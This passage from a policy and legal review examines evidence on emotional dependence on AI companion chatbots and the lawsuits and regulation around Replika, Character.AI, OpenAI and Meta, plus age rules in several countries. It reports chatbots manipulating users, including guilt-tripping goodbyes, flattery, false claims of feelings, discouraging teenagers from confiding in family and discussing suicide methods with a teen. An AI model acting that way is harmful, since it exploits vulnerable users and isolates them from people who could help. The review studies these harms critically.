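This may not conflict with the trials, because "loneliness" can mean two things. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), reviewing earlier work, distinguishes momentary loneliness, which a responsive companion can relieve, from loneliness that may grow if heavy, dependent use displaces human contact. Kirk and colleagues found something similar with mood. The warmer versions left people feeling slightly better after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month, and their psychological health did not improve. Someone who talks to a chatbot at midnight may be just as lonely a month later, but the relief that night still has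 some value, especially if nobody else is awake.

Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It concludes that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. The study did not assign anyone to use a companion. Nearly two-thirds of the sample also dropped out, though the analysis tried to correct for the dropout. For many people the habit does not last, as about a quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots altogether.

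### What young adolescents prefer

All these trials studied adults. The closest thing to a trial with younger users is an experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15 each read two short conversations. In both, a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages the student to speak to the group. The relational chatbot also expresses affection and commitment ("I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime"). The plainer one says that AI does not experience feelings and describes what students generally find helpful.

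Among the children who liked at least one of the chatbots, 67% preferred the relational style, 14% preferred the plainer one and 19% liked both equally. Parents were more cautious, but 53% still preferred the relational style for their child. Many parents may therefore disagree with a lawmaker who restricts warm chatbots on their behalf.

The children felt emotionally closer to the relational chatbot, rating it 3.62 out of 5 against 2.83 for the plainer one. They also found it more human-like, likeable and trustworthy. They rated it 0.41 points higher on helpfulness, but Kim and colleagues conclude that both styles seemed similarly helpful because this difference was not statistically significant. The plainer style may still be somewhat less useful to children, since the helpfulness gap was larger than the 0.31-point gap in trust, which was significant.

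Children who preferred the relational style reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the plainer style, and their parents reported worse family relationships. Kim and colleagues describe them as socially and emotionally vulnerable, but they were vulnerable only relative to the other group. They scored 51 for anxiety and 47 for family relationships, on scales where the population average is 50. The children who preferred the plainer style, about 35 of them, were further from average, with an anxiety score of 45. The results could mean that troubled children like warm chatbots, or that unusually calm children don't mind plain ones.

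A child can also prefer a chatbot without depending on it, just as a child can prefer a warm teacher to a dry one without depending on her. These children only read someone else's conversation for a few minutes, so the experiment could not show whether they would come to depend on such a chatbot. An anxious child might even benefit from using one.

### Users' own accounts

Dependence is easier to see in what users write about themselves. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) collected Reddit posts that a language model attributed to 13- to 17-year-olds based on clues such as a stated age or a mention of exams. They extracted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts and sorted them into seven overlapping themes. The largest, with 1,730 posts, covered guilt, stigma, trouble at school and loss of control. Another 1,553 posts described chatbots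 as comfort that was always available.

The researchers paraphrased the accounts to protect the writers. One user had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. That user already knew the chatbot was not real, so a notice saying "this is an AI" would have added no new information.

Other users described benefits. One tried out different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with people, and another practised romantic conversations and then found the courage to tell a crush how they felt. A third had used an app to manage their mental health but lost access to it because of an age restriction.

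The numbers do not show how common any of this is. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for terms linked to attachment, distress and overuse, and instructed the software to favour quotations about dependence, so the size of the largest theme partly reflects those choices. Teenagers who use chatbots moderately have little reason to post about it. No one verified the writers' ages, either.

The same limits apply to Shen and colleagues' analysis of 334 Reddit entries by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 32% described conflict with the rest of life, 23% relapse and 19% withdrawal. Another symptom, preoccupation, appeared in 55% of them but is weak evidence of dependence on its own.

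Their classification of the cases is more useful to lawmakers. Of the 224 entries they could classify, 125 were mainly about role-play stories, 86 about attachment to a companion and 13 about what they call "epistemic rabbit holes". A ban on chatbots claiming to have feelings might do little for the largest group, because many of these users are absorbed in a fictional world they can extend without limit.

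### What conversation logs show

Chat logs have one advantage over posts, since they record what people typed at the time. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were purely role-play. Coders checked users' messages for 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance, and separately for 35 kinds of harm. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of conversations but only 9.8% of users' messages, and found harm in 12 conversations (10.5%).

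The list includes fairly ordinary behaviour, so the 63% figure is less alarming than it sounds. The two most common codes were treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which included asking a character about its "life as a spy", and sharing details of one's private life. Emotional dependence on the chatbot appeared in 16 conversations, about one in seven. In five conversations, users said they had no need to talk to others, and in one the coders found compulsive return to the chatbot. The harms also varied. One man was distressed because Replika asked his name after he told it about his wife's affair, which is a sign of a bad product more than of dependence.

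Five conversations contained 61% of all the messages that showed overreliance. This fits OpenAI's finding that a small number of people account for much of the emotional use of ChatGPT.

The logs could also miss serious cases. Half of the users whose logs had usable dates donated records covering only a few hours, too short to show someone returning compulsively for weeks. Only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to donate their conversations. The most dependent users may have been too embarrassed to donate, or especially eager to, so the sample could understate or overstate the problem.

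Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could detect the behaviours automatically, as operators might have to under a duty to prevent dependence. At least one set-up met their standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours. None detected any examples of the other two, compulsive return and saying one didn't need to talk to other people. These two are among the closest to dependence, but the data contained only six examples of them. Monitoring the text would also mean analysing people's most private conversations, which Nguyen and colleagues warn could become surveillance.

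### What lawmakers can claim

A chatbot designed to seek a relationship can increase adults' attachment to it within a month, and giving up AI assistants made one group of regular users slightly less lonely. The evidence does not establish that heavy use causes loneliness or dependence, because participants in the studies behind that claim chose how much to use chatbots.

Teenagers may well be more susceptible to emotional dependence than adults, but none of these trials tested this. An ethics board would probably refuse to let researchers give 13-year-olds a chatbot tuned to increase attachment. It might accept a version of Zhao and colleagues' trial in which teenagers, with their parents' consent, went without chatbots for two weeks. For now, a law for minors has to rest mainly on precaution, which is a respectable reason to protect children, rather than on proof of harm.

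The evidence on single features is thinner still. Kirk and colleagues tested memory separately, and it mostly had no effect, even though participants clearly noticed it. Memory made them see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend, by 3 points out of 100. This is weak support for banning persistent memory to prevent dependence, although there may be good privacy reasons to limit it. The trial did not test a chatbot that stores years of users' confidences or one that uses them to sell a subscription.

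None of the trials here tested a chatbot's claims to have feelings separately from its other behaviour. Kirk and colleagues tested them together with humour, personality and self-disclosure, and Kim and colleagues combined them with praise and promises of support. A ban on such claims might therefore remove the main cause of attachment or leave it in place. Kim and colleagues suggest testing smaller elements, such as first-person pronouns and particular phrases of commitment.

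The case for limiting the relational style as a whole is somewhat stronger. In the British trial, people rated the relationship-seeking versions as no more helpful than the relationship-avoiding ones, so with such a limit adults would probably lose some enjoyment but little practical help. The limit would have to cover moderate warmth as well as extreme declarations of love, because attachment peaked at the moderate level.

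## Replika, Character.AI and OpenAI under existing law

A legislature can restrict chatbots as a precaution, but a family that sues a chatbot's maker has to prove that the product caused an injury. Regulators and families have still brought several cases under laws that predate companion chatbots, including data protection, product liability, negligence and consumer protection law.

### Replika and European data protection law

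Replika gives each user a customised avatar to talk to. Luka, a San Francisco company, launched it in 2017 and marketed it as a "virtual friend" that could improve people's emotional wellbeing. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to suspend the service in Italy because of risks to children, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025).

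The Garante could act because a companion chatbot processes personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a lawful basis to use such data, such as the person's consent or the need to carry out a contract. The Garante found that Luka had not identified one by 2 February 2023 and that its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka said minors could not use Replika, but it did not check users' ages at registration or afterwards. The Garante also found the age checks Luka later added deficient, as the European Data Protection Board reports in *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"*.

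In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million, ordered it to comply and opened a separate investigation into how the company had trained its language model. datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros* lists the GDPR articles that Luka breached, which cover lawful basis, transparency, collecting no more data than necessary and building data protection into a product's design.

These grounds made the case fairly easy to prove, because the Garante did not have to show that Replika had harmed a child or made anyone dependent. But they have little to do with manipulation. Luka could fix its paperwork and age checks and still offer adults a companion that makes them feel guilty for leaving. Two years after the suspension, the farewell audit still found manipulative goodbyes on Replika.

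### The loss of erotic role-play

In the same month as the Italian order, Luka stopped Replika from engaging in erotic role-play, a feature it had been selling to subscribers. The order concerned the data of users in Italy and did not require this change. Companions that people had treated as partners for months now changed the subject. Many users wrote on Reddit that they were grieving, some said the company had "lobotomised" their companion, and moderators of the main Replika forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March, Luka restored the feature for users who had joined before 1 February.

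In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues found that users who felt the update had changed their companion's identity were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version. In further studies, companion users reported feeling closer to their chatbot than to their best human friend. Jaime Banks found more varied reactions in *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), a survey of former users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023. Some were indifferent, others grieved deeply, and some tried to rebuild their companion on another service.

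Both studies concern adults and are evidence of distress rather than lasting harm. The people most willing to post or answer a survey were also probably the most attached. Still, the studies suggest that an abrupt restriction can hurt the dependent users it is meant to protect. A ban on claiming to have feelings could have a similar effect to Luka's update, because the companion would keep its name and face but behave differently. Advance notice, a gradual change and a way to save old conversations would cost an operator little. Some restrictions should still take effect immediately, such as a ban on sexual conversations with children.

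### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. He grew attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which ran the app, and Google, which had licensed that company's technology and hired some of its engineers.

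Garcia alleged that the app manipulated users with realistic characters and "misrepresents itself as a real person" and even a lover, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and of ways to report a problem. In later testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also blamed chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

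In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim, so Conway did not rule on whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. The law professor Eric Goldman reviewed her order claim by claim in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* and disagreed with most of it.

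**Product defect.** Under strict product liability, Garcia had to prove that Character.AI was a product, that its design was defective and that the defect caused the death, but not that the company was careless. Depending on the state, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits when a safer design was feasible. Comparisons between products have some value under the second test, so a lawyer could cite Flourish's clean result in the farewell audit as evidence of a safer design.

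Courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products. Conway therefore treated Character.AI as a product only where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Under this test, a missing age check is a defect, while the plot of a story is expression. Goldman calls the distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is reasonable for flattery and guilt trips, which consist of words, but weaker for age checks, notifications and time limits, which an operator can change without changing the dialogue.

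He also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring them. That argument became harder to make a month after the ruling, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law for pornography sites.

**Negligence** requires the claimant to show that the company owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and so caused the injury. Conway found a duty plausible because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

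A company's knowledge matters a great deal to this kind of claim. Garcia pointed out that Google had decided in 2021 not to launch the chatbot that preceded Character.AI, after employees worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". Conway thought this supported an inference that Google knew the product was defective. That inference helped Garcia proceed with a separate claim that Google had aided the wrongdoing. Goldman replies that the companies may have dealt with the problem after 2021, and that a judge could not consider evidence of that so early in a case.

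A **failure-to-warn** claimant must show that the company knew or should have known of a danger and gave no adequate warning, and that a warning would have prevented the injury. Garcia said that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. The claimant does not have to show that a better design existed. The claim makes more sense for parents than for users, because a parent who reads a warning can take the phone away.

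**Unfair or deceptive practice.** Florida, like other states, forbids companies to mislead consumers. A claimant must show that a practice would probably mislead a reasonable consumer, and a private claimant must usually also show a resulting loss. Garcia cited characters that insisted they were real people, and others with labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist". Goldman thinks these were closer to gameplay than to marketing. That is reasonable for a fantasy character such as a dragon queen, but less so for one that claims expertise in cognitive behavioural therapy, because a distressed 14-year-old may well believe it.

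Conway dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because she did not consider its conduct outrageous. She allowed an unusual claim for unjust enrichment to proceed, which alleged that the company had used Sewell's data to hold his attention and so obtain more data. Goldman objects that almost every business uses customers' data to encourage them to return.

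Causation would probably have been the hardest thing to prove at trial. Conway wrote that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects, but Garcia would still have had to connect those conversations to her son's death, and suicide usually has several causes.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case, relying on its users' right to receive speech rather than its own right to speak. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold that the Character A.I. LLM's output is speech" at that stage. Payne (2025), in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, rightly reported that she rejected the argument "at least for now".

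The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, calls Conway's analysis cursory in its document *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* Goldman goes further and says that words strung together are speech by definition, so the only open question is whose speech they are. He also cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which another court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users, reasoning that "addictive" seemed to be another way of saying the game was engaging.

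The critics are probably right that chatbot output is speech in some sense. If a state forbade chatbots to criticise its governor, few people would doubt that it was restricting speech. But accepting this would not have ended Garcia's case, because companies can be liable for some kinds of speech, such as false advertising, and a missing age check is not obviously speech. Goldman himself is uncomfortable defending a listener's right to receive words the listener was allegedly addicted to.

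No higher court reviewed the ruling. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. As the anonymous site swspeech.pages.dev notes, the case ended before it could produce binding precedent, so other judges may follow Conway's reasoning but do not have to.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy and its users' chats

Character Technologies, which had by then barred minors from open-ended chats, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company also blamed high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt, as Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports, so the lawsuits were probably not the only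 cause.

Users' chats were among the assets for sale in the bankruptcy. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the platform held private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The sale would also have included the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale, arguing that the company had promised not to sell personal data, and that state law barred the sale of sensitive chats and of any chats users had written as minors.

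On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of over $32 million. It said the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or associated data (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

This concession falls short of what the attorneys general asked for. Someone who confided in a character at 16 and is now 19 has an adult account, so the buyer would apparently get those chats. It would probably also get the chats of a child who registered with a false date of birth.

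### Raine and the states' suits against OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the case against OpenAI that most resembles Garcia's. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024, later told it about his suicidal thoughts, and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August. They alleged that the chatbot had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and they blamed design choices including persistent memory, human-like displays of empathy and constant agreement. Their claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and breach of California's unfair competition law.

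The Raines' strongest evidence of foreseeability probably comes from OpenAI's own software, which, according to their complaint, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. These warnings were about Adam specifically, whereas the argument about knowledge in Garcia's case relied on general worries from 2021.

OpenAI denied in November 2025 that it had caused the death, saying that Adam had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT. It also said that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, but this misuse defence is difficult to argue if the company could foresee that suicidal teenagers would behave this way. OpenAI added that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, which may persuade a jury either that the safeguards worked or that they did too little.

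State governments can sue even if no bereaved family has. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general became the first attorney general to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

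The eight states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They also say that OpenAI misled consumers about safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some of them also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI. Arizona's complaint is the most relevant to emotional dependence because it alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends.

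OpenAI responds that it already has parental controls, break reminders and safeguards for teenagers. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or building skills, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Neither figure refutes the allegation, because a girl who uses ChatGPT for chemistry can also confide in it at night, and the average can be under 15 minutes even if a few teenagers spend hours.

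The suits are at an early stage. Unlike the Raines, the states may not have to prove what caused any particular death, because a deception claim depends mainly on what OpenAI knew and what it told the public. But a deception claim has a limited effect on design, since a company can answer it by being more candid about the risks.

### The verdicts over addictive social media

Juries have already decided similar claims about the design of social media. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 largely protects social media companies from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).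 In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found against Meta in a case brought by the state. In August, a judge in the same case ordered Meta to pay a further sum for treatment and prevention (ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026)). Later that month, Meta settled with nearly every state, a week into a federal trial, according to The Malta Independent's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026).

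| Case | Sum | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Kaley against Meta and YouTube, jury verdict, March 2026 | $3 million, plus a recommended $3 million in punitive damages | The judge refused a new trial in June. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube said it would |
| New Mexico against Meta, jury verdict, March 2026 | $375 million | Meta said it would appeal |
| New Mexico against Meta, judge's order, August 2026 | $567 million | Meta said it would appeal |
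| Settlement between Meta and the states, August 2026 | Up to $18 billion over ten years | Subject to court approval when announced |

Kaley's verdict matters to chatbot cases mainly because she only had to prove that social media was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not the only cause or even the main one. Meta argued that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", but the jury was not persuaded. A chatbot company that points to a teenager's earlier troubles may also fail to persuade a jury.

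The precedent is less helpful on speech. Infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts contain, whereas a guilt trip consists of what the chatbot says. A chatbot company therefore has a stronger First Amendment defence than Meta had, but probably a weaker one under Section 230, because its own model writes the replies. Character.AI is a harder case because its customers write the characters' descriptions.

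Courts have also been more willing to award money than to redesign products. New Mexico's attorney general asked for changes to Meta's recommendation systems, but the judge declined to order changes to its algorithms because of Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). He did order Meta to keep improving how it detects young children. Meta's settlement with the other states went further on design, with default time limits and the disabling of features such as "like" counts. The eight states suing OpenAI may similarly get more from a settlement than from a judge.

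It is unclear whether the sums will deter large companies. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, and investors seemed unconcerned by New Mexico's $942 million, as Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) notes. Even the $18 billion settlement, spread over ten years, comes to less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year.

Deception claims can produce much larger sums, because the state can seek a penalty for every misleading act. In a separate New Mexico case about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, not addictive design, a jury found 43,899,720 violations by Meta, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the maximum was about $219 billion and that in October the judge set the amount at $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. A chatbot company that makes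 misleading safety claims to millions of users could face penalties calculated the same way.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Unfairness, unlike deception, does not require anyone to have been misled, so it could in principle cover a guilt trip that contains no false statement. Substantial injury would be hard to show, because there is little evidence about the effects of any single feature.

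In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots that children and teenagers use as companions. It wrote to Alphabet, Meta, Snap, Character Technologies, OpenAI and xAI (Ortutay, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*). The agency asked how the companies tested their chatbots for harm, limited children's use and made money from engagement. It used its power to demand information for a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. No penalty or published findings are known to have followed.

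A year later the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). This investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, so it could lead to penalties. The agency has not described the conduct it is examining (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026), and that conduct may have little to do with companionship.

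### The test conversation without a chatbot law

If the six messages in the test conversation caused the 15-year-old to lose an hour's sleep and nothing worse, she would have no realistic claim for product defect, negligence or failure to warn, because these claims depend on an injury.

Consumer protection law offers a little more. "Subscribe so I don't forget you" would be deceptive if the free version also kept her conversations, or if the paid version didn't keep them. "I'll be sad without you" is a harder case. A state could argue that the chatbot has no feelings and that a reasonable 15-year-old might believe it does. But the state would also have to show that the claim was likely to affect her decisions as a consumer. The compliment and "No one understands you like I do" are probably too vague to count as false statements.

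In Italy, the operator would need a lawful basis for using what she confided two days ago. That requirement might not be hard to meet, because Italian law lets children consent to online services' use of their data from age 14.

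## Age rules for social media and other online services

Lawmakers who write rules for chatbots mostly adapt older rules that protect children online. Some of those older rules require a parent's consent before a company collects a young child's data. Others set a minimum age or impose design duties on any service that children are likely to use. US states have since added laws on addictive social media feeds, and the court cases over those laws are the best guide to whether courts would uphold a ban on flattery by chatbots.

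### Parental consent in the United States

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998. Before a website or app collects personal information from a child under 13, it must tell a parent what it collects and get consent in a way that makes it likely the adult is the parent, such as a card payment or a signed form. The parent can later see the data and have the company delete it.

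These duties apply to services aimed at children under 13, and to other services only if the operator has actual knowledge that a particular user is under 13. This gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. A company can ask for a date of birth, turn away anyone who enters one that makes them under 13, and treat everyone else as older. This is largely why many services, including the most popular chatbots, set their minimum age at 13.

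The FTC and state attorneys general enforce the law, and the FTC can seek more than $50,000 per violation. In 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million over data that YouTube had collected from viewers of children's channels. Google had described YouTube as a general-audience service, but the evidence that it knew children were watching was unusually clear, because it had told the toy maker Mattel that YouTube was the leader in reaching children aged 6 to 11.

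Children commonly evade age rules, often with their parents' help. In a survey that danah boyd and colleagues published in 2011, 55% of American parents of 12-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account, and about three-quarters of those parents had helped create it. Many children under 13 also use chatbots.

COPPA limits how a company can use what young children tell its chatbot. Under rules the FTC revised in 2025, the company needs separate parental consent before it shares a child's data with another company to train AI. But the law doesn't regulate what the chatbot says to children. Once a parent has consented, COPPA doesn't limit how much a chatbot can flatter a 10-year-old, and it doesn't protect children who are 13 or older.

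### Design duties in the United Kingdom

The UK's Children's Code, which the Information Commissioner's Office has enforced since September 2021, covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use, including services intended for adults. A company must either establish its users' ages with enough certainty for the risks involved or apply the code's 15 standards to all users.

The standard closest to manipulation covers "nudge techniques", design features that steer people towards the choice the designer prefers, such as a large, bright "yes" button beside a small grey "no". Companies may not use them to lead children to hand over unnecessary personal data or turn off privacy protections. The 2019 draft also forbade nudging children to extend their use, but the final standard left this out. A chatbot could therefore breach the standard by coaxing a girl into sharing more about her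 family, but probably not by making her feel guilty for going to bed, because that would prolong her use rather than get data from her. A separate standard forbids using children's data in ways shown to be detrimental to their wellbeing, and its guidance mentions autoplay and notifications. That standard might apply if the chatbot used stored data about what she had confided to make her feel guilty, and the regulator could show that this was detrimental.

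The code is enforced only through data protection law. Courts and the regulator take it into account when deciding whether a company has broken that law, and fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 for letting large numbers of under-13s use the app without parental consent, although this happened before the code was being enforced.

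The code's clearest effect was on default settings. Steve Wood, a former deputy information commissioner, counted 128 child safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024, with the most in 2021, when enforcement began. That year YouTube turned autoplay off by default for under-18s and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late at night. The timing suggests that the code mattered, but a count of announcements doesn't show whether the changes helped children. Children whose accounts give their age as 18 or over also miss these protections. In 2022 the British communications regulator Ofcom found that about a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had such an account.

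### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts, and parents cannot waive the rule. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, initially considered ten platforms to be covered, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Platforms cannot rely on the age users declare. A court can fine a platform up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Children may still watch videos without logging in.

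Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and they blocked more than 300,000 others by March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. These counts may overstate the rule's success because one child can have several accounts. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives a better measure because it surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the rule began and about three months afterwards.

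| | Before the rule | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Had used social media without their parent knowing (share of social media users) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About seven in ten of the children who had an account before the rule still had one afterwards. Most had not needed a sophisticated workaround. Half of those with accounts said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed their age as 16 or over, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 11% had a parent's help getting around the rule, and 7% used a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location.

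The survey had no comparison group outside Australia, so it cannot show how much of the change the rule caused. Children also tend to open accounts as they get older, so the fall may slightly understate the rule's effect. The results are also a poor test of what a minimum age could achieve, because platforms had hardly begun to enforce it. Later figures were not much better. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a study in which 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds were still using social media six months after the rule began.

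The survey found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots or companions. It was reasonable to fear that children who lost social media would turn to chatbots, but so few had stopped using social media that the result is weak evidence of what would happen under a strict ban.

The regulator has since become tougher. In March it reported that platforms were letting users repeat face scans without limit (SBS, *Australia investigating tech giants over teen social media ban breaches*). In June the government proposed doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million and letting the commissioner demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). By October the commissioner was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, according to the responsible minister (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). The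 rule is also under challenge in Australia's High Court, where Reddit and a campaign group called the Digital Freedom Project argued against it in November. Reddit argues that it limits political expression (EconoTimes, 2026, *Australia’s High Court Hears Challenges to Under-16 Social Media Law*).

### How Australia's codes reach AI companions

Australia's minimum age for social media does not apply to an ordinary chatbot, because the law defines social media by interaction between users and a chatbot's user talks to software. Australia regulates AI companions through separate industry codes on age-restricted material, mainly pornography, extreme violence and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Industry drafted the codes, and the eSafety Commissioner registered and can enforce them. The six codes that cover chatbots and several other services took effect on 9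 March 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Duty of Care* (2025).

Under the relevant code, according to *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026), a chatbot provider first assesses in writing how likely the chatbot is to generate restricted material, based on its design and how many children use it. If the risk is high, the provider must check users' ages and keep children out. If the risk is medium, it can choose between age checks and safeguards that stop the chatbot producing such material. It must also handle complaints, report to the regulator every year and employ trust and safety staff. Websites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face, must also require their customers to comply.

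A provider that disobeys a direction to comply faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The eSafety Commissioner's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026) lists chatbots that can generate sexually explicit material among the regulator's first enforcement priorities. In October 2025, the regulator had already sent notices demanding information from four companion services, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, with penalties of up to A$825,000 a day for failing to answer (eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety requires providers of AI companion chatbots to explain*). Its review of the four, published in March 2026, found that most relied on the age users declared (CADE Project's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online*). Some have improved their age checks since receiving the notices, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety report shows AI companions are putting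 children at risk*.

Fraser and colleagues think the codes are a good start but target the wrong thing. They call age barriers "locks" and content filters "blocks", and argue that neither affects the relationship between a user and a chatbot. Dependence grows over months of private conversation in which every message may be harmless on its own. All six lines of the test conversation would comply with the code. Locks also do nothing for lonely adults, or for teenagers once they turn 18.

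Fraser and colleagues still support age limits for chatbots, and consider them easier to justify than a social media ban because children keep access to safer versions. They also want a general duty of care that would require providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in their users' best interests. They expect companies to object that they couldn't know in advance what such a duty required. That objection has some force, and it tends to lead to broad duties being narrowed. Fraser and colleagues think this is why Britain's online safety law ended up as a list of fairly specific rules.

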